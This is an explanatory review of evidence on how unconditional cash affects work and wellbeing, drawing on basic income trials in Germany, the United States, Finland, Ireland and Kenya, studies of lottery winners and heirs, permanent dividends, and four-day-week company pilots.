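The payments in the American trial did not improve recipients' mental health on average. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.028 SD, about a tenth of the German effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the German trial had only 107 recipients. The margin of error for the German effect runs from 0.16 to 0.45 SD, and its lower end is still about 0.10 SD without the adjustment for starting scores. But small trials often overstate the effects they find, so a larger German trial might well find a smaller gain.

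The researchers registered their plans publicly before the trial but did not list the wellbeing questions. This is less of a concern because they analysed every wellbeing question from the first survey, which they had finalised before the draw, rather than picking those with the best results.

Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that German recipients had the money to themselves. American recipients' spending suggests they shared it with their households. An American household of three that shared the extra $11,400 a year had $3,800 per person, while each German recipient had €14,400. The real gap is smaller because larger households share rent and bills, but the German payment was still probably at least twice as generous per person. German recipients also didn't have to agree with anyone about how to spend the money.

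The German recipients had both more money and more control over it than the American ones, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The American researchers could compare recipients who lived alone with those who had families, although these groups differ in other ways. A cleaner test of control would give some couples €1,200 each and others €2,400 in one partner's name. If control matters, the couples with separate payments should gain more from the same total. To test the amount, researchers could randomly assign people who live alone to receive either €400 or €1,200.

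The Americans were also poorer than the Germans. Excluding property, their household wealth was close to zero or negative, and 22% were single mothers. Economists would normally expect a poorer group to gain more from extra money. Bohmann and colleagues argue that Germany's health insurance and benefits already covered the basics, so recipients could spend the payments on friends, travel and leisure, while Americans had more urgent needs to meet. That may be right, but paying off an overdue bill should also reduce stress. Repeating the German trial in the United States with employed single people on similar incomes would show how much the country matters.

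Another of their explanations is that some Americans stopped working, and so lost the routine and company of a job. This can explain very little. Labor market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points in the American trial, and the German data cannot rule out a fall of that size in Germany. If about four people in a hundred stopped working, each of them would have to lose more than 7 SD of mental health to cancel a gain of 0.3 SD for everybody, which is more harm than leaving a job could plausibly do.

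The German recipients knew that they had won and that a charity campaigning for basic income was paying them, so they might have given more positive answers out of gratitude or to help the cause. Their reports about work matched official records, and they were no more supportive of basic income than the comparison group. But accurate reports of working hours, which can be checked, don't prove that reports of mood are unbiased. A better argument against bias is that American recipients also knew they were getting the money, in a trial with well-known links to the basic income debate, and did not report better mental health.

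Losing the draw could also have made the comparison group unhappier. That might explain some of the effect on purpose, since the group's scores fell, but not much of the effect on mental health, since its scores hardly changed while recipients' improved. Bohmann and colleagues also compared the group with a large national survey of German households up to 2023 and found no sign that its satisfaction had changed differently from other people's.

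The researchers had hoped to check the survey answers by measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in participants' hair, but too few people provided usable samples. Health insurance records could show whether recipients took fewer antidepressants or less sick leave. Many recipients would probably agree to share them, since 99 of the 107 let researchers see their employment records. Insurance records would help detect flattering answers but would not rule out the effect of disappointment, because people upset at not being chosen for the payments might really need more treatment. To rule that out, researchers would need a second comparison group of similar people who had never heard of the payments.

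## Other income trials in cities, among artists and in poor countries

The German trial and the trial by Vivalt and colleagues were unusually careful, but both paid only people aged 21 to 40 in rich countries. Other trials since 2017 have paid low-income mothers in American cities, unemployed Finns, Irish artists and whole villages in Kenya. Recipients worked less in some of these trials and more in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on what the money allowed them to do.

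### American city pilots

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?*, counted 122 American pilots that started between 2017 and 2025. Definitions vary, and the Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) puts the number above 250. The 122 pilots gave $481 million to about 41,000 people, and the average pilot paid $616 a month for a year and a half. Only 35 had assigned the money at random and published results, and 30 of those reported how many people had jobs.

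Across the 30 trials, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. The results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver, with a median fall of half a point. Much of that spread is probably noise, because the median trial had 151 recipients, and a trial of that size could easily show an 11-point gap in either direction even if the money had no effect. The trials also lost 37% of their participants on average, which makes the estimates even less certain.

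The four largest trials, which enrolled 55% of all recipients, gave more consistent results.

| Trial | Recipients | Average monthly payment | Months | Change in share employed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 | 12 | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $300 | 9 | +0.2 |
| Texas and Illinois (Vivalt and colleagues) | 1,000 | $1,000 | 36 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | $500 | 24 | −5 |

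Employment fell by 3.2 points on average in these four trials and rose by 1.4 points in the other 26. The overall average, a rise of 0.8 points, gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as Los Angeles. Weighted by number of recipients, the average is a fall of about 0.4 points.

Some large trials were still weak. The one in Los Angeles relied on surveys and lost 55% of its sample, and the one in Chelsea paid people for only nine months in the middle of the pandemic. The trial by Vivalt and colleagues kept almost all its participants, so its fall of about four points is probably the best single estimate. But all 30 trials overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when jobs, prices and government benefits were changing quickly.

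University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) reports that in Compton, employment fell by 13 percentage points among people who had worked part-time before the trial but didn't change among full-time workers. Household income excluding the payments fell by $333 a month, or about 67 cents per dollar of the average payment. That would be a much stronger response than the 28 cents per dollar that Vivalt and colleagues found for households. However, Compton families also spent $302 a month less than the comparison group, even though they should have been about $167 a month better off with the payments included. The surveys may have missed some of their income or spending.

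### Opposite conclusions from overlapping studies

The Economic Security Project reviewed more than 40 pilots for *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concluded that cash strengthens employment. The group campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded some of the pilots, while Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in method, though readers might suspect either side of finding what it hoped to find.

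Some of the Economic Security Project's strongest examples compare the same people before and after the payments. Employment rose from 37% to 66% in a Seattle pilot and from 49% to 63% in a Saint Paul pilot, but the project gives no comparison group for either. People may have worked more anyway, as the comparison group did in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues.

The two reviews also measure employment differently. The Economic Security Project reports that full-time employment among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points over the year. Corinth and Mayhew estimate an effect of zero there, because they measure the share of people with any job and compare recipients with people who didn't get the money. Both figures could be right if part-time workers moved to full-time jobs, or if full-time work rose in the comparison group too.

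The Economic Security Project also found that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. This figure counts each pilot equally, whatever its size or design. If the payments had no effect, roughly half of the pilots would still show a rise by chance, and more than half would in a recovering job market. The project cites the Texas and Illinois trial's finding that single parents were 18% less likely to hold two jobs, but leaves out the trial's overall fall in employment.

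The memo is more useful on what people did after cutting their hours. Single parents in Texas and Illinois spent more time with their children. In Austin, 9% of participants reduced their hours. Half of them said they used the time to build skills, and the rest spent more time on care. Recipients in several other cities said they gave up second jobs or overtime to be with their children. These accounts resemble the reasons Mincome recipients gave, and people may again have left out less flattering reasons.

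### Unemployed people in Finland and the Netherlands

In 2017 and 2018 Finland's benefits agency, Kela, paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen people who had been receiving unemployment benefits. The payment was about as large as the basic benefit it replaced, so most recipients were no richer at first. But they did not have to look for work to receive it. They also kept it if they found a job, so they had more to gain financially from working than before.

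Kela reported that recipients worked 78 days between November 2017 and October 2018, six days more than the comparison group. The payment can't explain all of that difference, because the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, and this affected more of the comparison group than of the recipients. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported more trust in other people and in public institutions. But Kela asked these questions only once, by phone near the end of the trial. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and happier people may have been more willing to do so.

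Several Dutch cities, including Utrecht, Groningen and Tilburg, relaxed their welfare rules for randomly chosen claimants at around the same time. They excused some from the duty to apply for jobs, gave others more personal help, and let others keep more of their earnings. The effects on work and wellbeing were mostly small. Claimants who no longer had to apply for jobs found work about as often as those who still had to, which suggests that the duty did little to get people into work.

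*Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries* (2024), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 27 studies of ten experiments, including those in Finland and the Netherlands and the negative income tax experiments. Payments reduced food insecurity by 0.41 standard deviations in one study and 0.57 in another. Mental distress fell and life satisfaction rose when payments came on top of existing benefits, but not when they closely resembled those benefits. Self-rated physical health did not improve.

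The review is a weak basis for firm conclusions. The reviewers judged 25 of the 27 studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, usually because of participants dropping out or how researchers analysed and reported the results. Of the 176 outcomes, 170 appeared in only one study. The review also omits the German trial and the recent American ones because its search for studies ended in 2022.

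### Irish artists

In most of these trials, recipients had to work out what to do with any time the money freed. Artists wanted to spend it on their art, so Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts is a useful test of whether money helps people pursue a purpose they already have.

The Irish government chose 2,000 artists and arts workers by lottery and paid them €325 a week from August 2022. It taxed the payments as self-employment income. The comparison group received €650 a year for completing two surveys annually, according to the Basic Income Earth Network's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025).

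Recipients of Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts spent more time on their art than the comparison group, and the gap grew. Hot Press' *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* (2023) reported a gap of 3.5 hours a week in the early results. Gov.ie's *Arts Sector gathers to discuss Status of the Artist in Ireland* put it at 8 hours after a year, and gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts* put it at 11 hours after two years. After one year, recipients also invested €550 a month more in their practice, nearly two-fifths of the payment before tax.

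Recipients worked only 3 hours a week less outside the arts in the early results, and 3.5 hours less after two years, according to Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success*. That accounts for only about a third of the 11 extra hours. The other 7.5 hours may have come from leisure, housework, sleep, or arts jobs such as teaching that artists don't count as their own practice.

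Whether the payment made artists work more or less depends on whether their art counts as work or as something they enjoy for its own sake, and for many artists it is probably both. If it is work, they worked about 7.5 hours more in total, the opposite of what the income effect predicts. If it is something they enjoy, they used the money to spend more time on it, as the theory predicts.

The 11 hours may also be too high, because artists who receive a stipend for making art have a reason to report making it, and they knew the government was using their answers to decide whether to continue the scheme. Novara Media reports that recipients also made 3.9 more pieces of work in six months than the comparison group. Pieces are easier to remember than hours, but artists reported those themselves too. The effect was smaller in New York, where the Economic Security Project reports that artists in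 one programme spent nearly four hours a week more on their work than non-participants.

RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts* puts life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 for recipients and 6 for the comparison group, and gov.ie reports that recipients were less likely to experience depression or anxiety. A one-point gap would be a larger effect than in the German trial, but the figures are rounded, so the true gap could be much smaller. Among recipients, 31% could live from their art alone, compared with 22% of the comparison group.

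These gains may have come from relief from poverty rather than from more time for meaningful work, because many of the artists were poor. The artists' union Praxis (2025) quotes an official finding that 50.7% of Irish artists lived in enforced deprivation, compared with 15.7% of the population. Enforced deprivation means going without at least two of eleven basic items. Being able to heat their home would make most people less anxious, even if they spent no more time on art. Researchers could test this by giving the same money to people with similar incomes but no vocation like art, and seeing whether their wellbeing improves as much.

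Ireland made the scheme permanent in February 2026. The new version pays 2,000 artists €325 a week in three-year cycles, after which each artist's payments end (Keady, 2026, *Basic income scheme for the arts becomes permanent in Ireland*). Payments from the pilot had stopped in January, and Abrams (2026) reported in The Art Newspaper that applications for the new scheme would open in May. Campaigners had wanted a much larger scheme. The culture minister, Patrick O'Donovan, called it a start and said he hoped to see it expanded.

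### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

Few researchers have been able to promise people money for long enough to change how they plan their lives. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the first results of an attempt in rural Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that two of the researchers help direct without pay, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. Every adult was promised about $0.75 a day, for twelve years in 44 villages and for two years in 80 villages. In another 71 villages each adult received about $500 at once, and the remaining 100 villages got nothing.

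The researchers surveyed households nearly two years after the payments began. By then, all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only the twelve-year group expected much more money. The table shows annual hours of work per household, with asterisks marking differences significant at the 5% level.

| Type of work | Hours in unpaid villages | Twelve-year payments | Two-year payments | Lump sum |
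|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for wages | 1,032 | −100* | −69 | −27 |
| Own business, not farming | 523 | +96 | +91* | +82 |
| Own farm | 1,197 | +66 | +88* | +25 |
| Total | 2,752 | +62 | +110 | +79 |

Total hours did not fall in any group. The margin of error for the twelve-year group rules out a drop of more than about 3%, which would be a small response to a decade of guaranteed income. Households on twelve-year payments cut their paid work for others by about two hours a week, all of it in farming, but added slightly more than that on their own farms and in their own businesses. Village wages rose as people left these jobs.

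The payments had similar effects on self-employment in all three groups, but the number of businesses grew by 20% in the lump-sum villages, 14% in the twelve-year villages and 5% in the two-year villages, where the increase could be due to chance. The lump sum also raised household income by about half, more than twice as much as the twelve-year payments did.

### Why cash can increase work

Unconditional cash can raise what self-employed people earn from an hour of work, though it doesn't change an employee's hourly pay. A woman who sews by hand in a Kenyan village could use the cash to buy a sewing machine and produce more per hour. That gives her a reason to work more, which can outweigh the income effect. Few people in these villages can get a bank loan to buy the machine instead; only 13% of households had a bank account.

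Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated household that has savings of $1,432, income of $210 a month and payments of another $131 a month, in dollars adjusted for local prices. If a shop costs $2,900 to open, the household would have to save every payment for about eleven months, or longer if its savings lose value. A household with a lump sum of $3,000 can open the shop immediately. In the simulation, households on twelve-year payments save up and open it later, but those on short-term payments never do, because their payments would be about to end by the time they could afford it. If the shop costs only $1,450, all three groups open it immediately.

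How people saved fits this account. Many Kenyans belong to savings clubs whose members pay into a shared pot and take turns receiving all of it. Households on twelve-year payments put about 70% more into these clubs than households in villages that received no payments, while those on two-year payments put in only 8% more. Customers also matter, as the payments amounted to about 11% of household spending in the villages and most of the growth was in shops. A recipient who opened a shop in an American city would have had few neighbours with extra money to spend there.

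Trials elsewhere suggest that this pattern is common in poor countries. Knight (2026), writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, quotes the abstract of a meta-analysis of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that payments raised labour supply and psychological wellbeing on average. In *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy in Rural Malawi* (2026), Knight describes a village where people used payments of about $700 each to buy sewing machines and goats, and to open a food stall and a makeshift cinema. Without a comparison village, these examples show what is possible but not what would have happened anyway.

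In Kenya, wellbeing improved in all three groups. In the unpaid villages, 47% of people had scores indicating a risk of depression. The share was 8 percentage points lower in the twelve-year villages, 7 points lower in the two-year villages and 4 points lower in the lump-sum villages. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had spent their lump sum on a business might worry more because they had nothing left to fall back on if it failed. People in all three groups also rated their lives about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But the twelve-year group felt slightly less in control of their lives than people in unpaid villages. This is surprising because households in that group were leaving employers to work for themselves, but the difference was only weakly significant and may be due to chance.

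### What predicts whether people work more

Poverty predicts how cash affects work fairly well across countries, but less well within the United States. Corinth and Mayhew found a modest tendency for employment effects to be more negative in pilots whose participants had higher incomes. But the recipients in Los Angeles and Compton were poor by American standards, and they appear to have worked less. They mostly worked for employers, and $500 a month doesn't raise the hourly pay of a warehouse job. In rural Kenya, 73% of households already ran a farm and 21% had another business, which they could put the money into.

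The length of payments does not predict whether people work more or less. In the Seattle–Denver experiment, families on five-year plans reduced their hours more than those on three-year plans. In Kenya, total hours did not fall whether people expected money for two more months or ten more years. Longer payments have a larger income effect, but they also give people more time to save for an investment. Small payments may have little effect on work however long they last. An American trial called Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month for 76 months, and employment fell by one percentage point.

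The best predictor may be whether people had a project that the money made possible. That would explain why Irish artists put in more hours at their art and why Kenyans opened shops. It would also help explain the American results, since Urban Labs reports that recipients in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to do so. But nobody has tested this directly, and it is easy to identify a project after the results are in. The Kenyan experiment could test it better. GiveDirectly encouraged a random selection of households to plan how they would use the money, and reminded others that they could save it. Banerjee and colleagues did not examine these groups in their first results. If the households encouraged to plan worked more than the others, that would be good evidence that having a project matters.

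## Lottery winners, heirs and permanent dividends

Most cash trials end after a few years, and recipients know this. Lottery winners keep their prize, and a large one can be worth several years' pay, so winners can afford much more time off than trial recipients.

People who buy more tickets win more often, so winners and non-winners differ even before the draw. But among people who hold the same number of tickets in the same draw, only chance decides who wins. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, uses this to study 200,937 players of three Swedish lotteries. In a savings lottery, banks gave some account holders prizes instead of paying interest. In a subscription lottery, the researchers compared each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month. In a scratch-card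 lottery, people with a winning card went on morning television and drew another ticket that set the size of their prize. Within each comparison, players' income, education and age did not predict how much they won.

Lottery studies can't show how people who never play would respond. The Swedish players were about seven years older than the average adult, and those in two of the lotteries were less educated than other Swedes of the same age and sex, though their incomes were similar. These differences probably matter less than they seem to, because about half of Swedes held a prize-linked savings account in the late 1980s, and winners in the savings lottery responded much like the others. A bigger limitation is that winners are rare, so their behavior reveals little about what would happen if everyone in a country had more money.

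### What Swedish winners gave up to work less

Swedish lottery winners' pre-tax earnings fell by about 1,070 kronor a year for every 100,000 kronor they won. J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?*, a summary based on an earlier draft, gives 1,150 kronor for the year of the win. The drop began almost immediately and lasted at least ten years, narrowing mainly as winners reached retirement age.

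A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, reduced the working week by 1.3 hours on average. The reduction was the same in the American trial by Vivalt and colleagues and in the German trial, but the Swedes responded differently. People who stopped working accounted for roughly 40% of the fall in winners' earnings over the first five years and about a quarter by the tenth year. The rest came from people who kept working but earned less, mostly because they worked fewer hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation.

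Winners spent little of the prize on time off. They gave up about 580 kronor a year in after-tax earnings for every 100,000 won. The average winner was 49, about 16 years from the usual Swedish retirement age of 65, so the total comes to about 9,400 kronor, or just under a tenth of the prize. Cesarini and colleagues used a model to extend this to whole lifetimes, and estimated that a 20-year-old would put about 17% of a prize towards working less, and a 60-year-old 4%.

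Winners could have behaved this way because they were careful planners or because they were slow to change their habits. One of the lotteries helps separate these explanations because it paid some winners a lump sum and others a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. Impatient people would probably cut their work more after a lump sum. The two groups responded similarly, which suggests that lump-sum winners spread the money over many years.

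Married winners earned 980 kronor less a year per 100,000 won, and their spouses earned 520 less. In the two lotteries where the ticket or account clearly belonged to one person, winners accounted for 79% to 89% of the couple's drop in earnings and kept about four-fifths of the prize money that remained in the couple's accounts. So it mattered which spouse won, although economists often treat a couple as a single decision-maker with one budget. This gives some support to the idea that German recipients gained more than American ones because they controlled the money themselves, though the evidence is about work rather than wellbeing.

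### Dutch and American winners

Since 2000, Dutch employees have had the right to ask for more or fewer hours in their existing job, and an employer needs a business reason to refuse. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* (Picchio, Suetens and van Ours, 2015) found that a Dutch lottery prize of €100,000 reduced earnings by about €1,100 after one year, €1,600 after two and almost €1,800 after three. Winners were no more likely to stop working. Most of the drop in earnings came from young single people without children.

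American winners more often stopped working altogether. Golosov and colleagues used tax records to follow 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000, and compared them with people who won in later years. About half of the fall in winners' wages came from people stopping work. Each extra $100,000 reduced the share of winners with a job by 5.2 percentage points among the poorest quarter and 2.3 points among the richest quarter. This may be because many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, as in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues.

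Some American winners also seem to have used the money to get a better job. An extra $10,000 a year in unearned income made winners 2 percentage points more likely to move to an employer that paid lower wages on average, and 2 points less likely to move to one that paid more. Golosov and colleagues think these winners accepted lower pay in return for better conditions. That is a reasonable guess, but the tax records cover only what the firms paid.

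### Why the American response looks so much larger

The response of about 50 cents per dollar in the tax records is far above the best-known earlier American estimate, 11 cents, from *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote. They surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, when it paid major prizes in 20 yearly instalments. About 46% of those they contacted replied, and the analysis covered 237 winners of major prizes and 259 winners of only small ones.

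Golosov and colleagues reproduced most of the gap when they measured their own winners' response the way the Massachusetts researchers had. The table shows how much less people earned for each extra dollar or krona of yearly prize income.

| Whose earnings, and how the prize is counted | American tax records | Other study |
|---|---|---|
| Household, after tax, 2.5% interest | 52 cents | Sweden, 33 |
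| Household, before tax, 2.5% interest | 33 cents | |
| Winner only, before tax, 2.5% interest | 24 cents | |
| Winner only, before tax, 10% interest | 13 cents | Massachusetts, 11 |

The first adjustment is for tax, because the United States taxes lottery prizes as ordinary income and winners have much less to spend than the announced amount. Dividing the fall in earnings by the pre-tax prize makes the response look weaker. Leaving out the change in the spouse's earnings makes it look weaker still.

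The interest rate matters because researchers have to convert a lump sum into a yearly income. Suppose a 44-year-old wins $100,000 after tax, expects to live to 80 and spends the money evenly. The prize provides about $4,100 a year at 2.5% interest and about $9,400 at 10%. If the household then earns $2,300 less a year, its earnings fall by about 56 cents per dollar of prize income at the lower rate and about 25 cents at the higher one, even though its behavior is the same.

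The lower rate is more realistic because it is close to the real interest rate Americans could get on safe savings at the time. Golosov and colleagues also used the investment income on winners' tax returns to estimate their yearly spending, without assuming that they spread the money evenly. They found that the unearned income winners used rose by about $8,300 a year, close to the $7,500 they got by assuming even spending at 2.5%.

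Larger prizes also reduce earnings by less per dollar won. Annual earnings fell by more than $5.50 for every $100 won among Americans who won less than $300,000, but by less than $1 among those who won more than $1 million. Someone who has already stopped working can't work less in response to a larger prize. The median prize in the Massachusetts study was $750,000 even without the biggest winners, compared with $68,000 in the tax records.

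Even when measured in the same way, the Swedish response is about two-fifths smaller than the American one. Large prizes may explain part of the gap, because the Swedish estimate depends heavily on prizes above a million kronor. When Cesarini and colleagues left out the largest prizes, the Swedish response rose by 10% to 30%, not enough to close the gap. It is unclear from these studies what explains the rest. Americans tend to work longer hours, so they may value an extra hour off more, but other differences between the two countries could matter as much.

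The lottery response is also larger than the 28 cents per dollar that Vivalt and colleagues found for American households receiving monthly cash. Those households had low incomes, and poorer lottery winners responded less. The poorest quarter of American winners earned $1.30 less a year per $100 won, compared with $2.30 for all winners. If they spread the money over their lives as other winners did, their response would be about 30 cents per dollar, close to the trial's result.

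### What winners say they did

*Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports on a 2005 Swedish survey of people who had won more than 500,000 kronor since 1994, which had a 57% response rate. Fewer than 12% had left their job, 16% had shortened their hours and about 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, which in most cases lasted less than a month. The other 62% had done none of these.

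The same survey suggests that money was only part of the decision. Berglund (2009), in *Viljan att förvärvsarbeta efter en lotterivinst* ("The will to do paid work after a lottery win"), analysed 227 winners who had a job when they won, and 21% of them said they now spent less time in paid work. The odds of working less were almost four times as high for winners whose family and friends expected them to take more time off. The odds were less than a third as high for winners who fully agreed that having a job was very important to them, and were also lower for those who remembered an encouraging atmosphere at work.

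These answers came after the win, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Cutting their hours may have led some people to think a job matters less, or to remember their family as encouraging the choice. But the pattern resembles the one in Dauphin, where some people joined Mincome because their neighbours had.

Very large prizes have larger effects. In the Massachusetts study, 43 winners received an average of $160,000 a year in 1986 dollars. The share with any earnings fell from 70% in the year before the win to 33% six years after it. It also fell among people who had won only small prizes, from 69% to 57%, because many in both groups were near retirement. The fall was 25 percentage points larger among the big winners, so the money probably led about a quarter of them to stop working. Picchio and colleagues describe an American survey by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan in which one in four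 people who had won at least a million dollars stopped working. Neither sample was large, but both suggest that many people keep working when they have no financial need to.

There is almost no direct evidence of what winners did with their free time. The Swedish, Dutch and American researchers worked mostly from tax and employment records, which show what people earned but not how they spent their time off, and none collected time diaries. In the 2005 questionnaire, winners reported whether they spent more, less or the same time on a list of activities, but Berglund analysed only the answers about paid work.

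American tax records show that lottery winners were about 25% more likely to move house in the year after a win, often to less crowded areas with longer commutes. Single winners were slightly more likely to marry, and married winners slightly less likely to divorce. For each extra $100,000 won, the share of employees who went into low-paid self-employment rose by half a percentage point, or about 14%, but the share who started a business earning more than $15,000 a year didn't change. Some of the newly self-employed may have been turning a hobby into a small business. Swedish winners, by contrast, earned less from self-employment than other players.

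A diary study of winners would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask a few hundred large-prize winners and a similar number of small-prize winners to keep a diary for several days. Since the average Swedish winner of a million kronor worked only 1.3 fewer hours a week, a small study might find no difference, so it would make sense to focus on people who won several million.

### Satisfied, but not clearly happier

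In autumn 2016, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed players of the Swedish subscription and scratch-card lotteries, between about 5 and 22 years after the draws. They sent the survey to almost 5,000 people, according to Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, and about two-thirds (3,334) replied. Of the respondents, just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research.

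Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference had not faded after ten years. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but that difference could be due to chance. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* reports that the effects on both happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. Lindqvist's explanation is that people rate their happiness by how they feel at the moment, but judge their satisfaction by whether they have what they can reasonably expect from life.

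The German trial also found gains in mental health, but among younger people and sooner after the money arrived, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, the Swedish result makes it less likely that money alone improves people's mood for long.

The winners' extra satisfaction came mostly from their finances. They were much more content with their money, but not with their health or their relationships with friends and family. Lindqvist suggests that shorter working hours may also have helped. That is possible, but if a million kronor frees 1.3 hours a week, most large-prize winners gained only a few hours a week, and most of them still had much of the money ten years later. The survey did not ask directly about purpose, though its mental health questions included the related matter of whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems.

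### People who expect the money

Far more people inherit money than win it. In the Swiss canton of Bern, inheritances above 10,000 francs were 25 times as common as lottery wins of that size, and worth 25 times as much in total. *Inheritance and Labor Supply* (Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues, 2026) covers 135,150 inheritances and 5,340 lottery wins in the canton's tax records from 2002 to 2019. It compares people of the same age who received different amounts in the same year, which helps separate the effect of the money from that of grief. Grief might also make people work less, but it is unlikely to depend much on the size of the inheritance.

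When the money arrived, heirs' earnings fell by only about half as much as those of people who had won a similar amount in a lottery. But many heirs, unlike lottery winners, can plan for the money. A woman who expects to inherit a house at 58 can save less and work a little less in her forties, so she has already made part of the adjustment by the time her parents die. Brülhart and colleagues used a model to include these earlier changes. It implies that heirs give up about 31 cents of earnings over their lives for each franc they inherit, compared with about 15 cents for lottery winners.

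The larger lifetime estimate is less certain than the smaller fall on receipt, which comes directly from the records. The model assumes that heirs anticipate about three-quarters of the inheritance. If most people are reluctant to plan around their parents' death, or wrongly expect the money to be spent on care, the lifetime response would be smaller.

Heirs aged 55 to 64 cut their earnings most, and between 60 and 64 the whole effect came from early retirement. Swedish lottery winners over 50 were barely more likely to retire, probably because the country's pension system steers most people to stop at 65. Women who inherited between the ages of 35 and 44 cut their earnings about as much as those aged 55 to 64, which Brülhart and colleagues link to traditional expectations about who looks after children. Across all ages, women cut their earnings about twice as much as men. The tax records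 do not include working hours, so the idea that the younger women spent more time with their children is inferred from their age.

The American industrialist Andrew Carnegie thought that a large inheritance would lead the heir to live "a less useful and less worthy life". The Swiss study supports him only on paid work, and the effect there is modest. Brülhart and colleagues estimate that inheritance reduces total work in the economy by 0.5% to 1.9%. A parent who leaves a job to raise young children, or a 61-year-old who retires to care for a sick husband, appears in the data only as lost earnings.

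### Permanent payments to everyone

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly all residents, including children, since 1982. The amount varies but has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 per person. Because nearly everyone in a community receives it, researchers can use it to study effects on the local economy that they can't study with lottery wins.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before Alaska's dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people wanted to work less, while extra spending in local shops created jobs for others.

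The dividend is too small to test either effect well. If a single Alaskan responded like the American lottery winners, a $1,500 dividend would reduce their earnings by about $750 a year, or 1.5% of a $50,000 salary. A change that small would be hard to detect in one state whose economy also rises and falls with the price of oil. The result suggests that small permanent payments don't lead many people to leave work, but it is weaker evidence about payments large enough to live on.

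The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, made larger payments. In 1996 it began sharing the profits of a new casino equally among its members, who each received an average of about $4,000 a year in the early years. Researchers had been following 1,420 local children since 1993 for a study of mental health, and about a quarter of the children were Native American. The researchers could compare Cherokee families with neighbours who did not receive the payments, both before and after the payments started.

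Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2010), in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, found that parents did not leave work. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of education by age 21. Costello, Compton and colleagues (2003), in *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology*, found that children whose families rose out of poverty had fewer behavioural problems but no less anxiety or depression. The payments also seem to have made some of the children more likely to vote as adults.

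The casino also created jobs, so the dividends may not have caused all of these changes. Costello and colleagues attributed much of the improvement in behaviour to closer supervision by parents. If these parents were working as much as before, they must have found the time elsewhere or been less tired at home. The researchers used interviews rather than time diaries, so they could not tell which.

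## Company trials of the four-day week

Cash recipients in Germany and the United States, and Swedes who won a million kronor, worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than similar people who got little or nothing. Employees whose companies moved to a four-day week worked about five fewer hours a week on the same pay. The company trials are therefore better evidence of what people do with a large block of free time, although employers decided to free that time.

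In the usual model, called 100–80–100, employees keep 100% of their pay, work 80% of their previous hours and agree to produce 100% of their previous output. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, a research protocol, distinguishes this model from part-time work, where pay falls along with hours, and from compressed hours, where people work the same hours over fewer days.

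The non-profit 4 Day Week Global grew out of a shorter week that its founders had introduced at their own firm, and its trials have involved about 375 companies, according to Scimex's *4-day workweek makes workers happier and more confident at their jobs*. To produce the same output in 80% of the time, employees must produce 25% more per hour, so companies typically spend about eight weeks reorganising their work before reducing hours.

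*The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies adapted to a shorter week in the British pilot of 2022, which involved 61 companies and about 2,900 staff for six months. Companies held fewer and shorter meetings, set aside hours for uninterrupted work, and automated reports and emails. Brewers at one craft brewery timed each step of brewing with phones in their pockets. Of the 23 companies where researchers held interviews, only two hired more people to make the shorter week possible, and only a handful planned to produce less.

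Companies could choose their own schedule as long as pay stayed the same and hours fell by a meaningful amount. About a third gave everyone Fridays off. Others staggered the days off to stay open all week, and a seasonal restaurant worked longer hours in summer and shorter ones in winter. Some gave the day off only if staff met targets.

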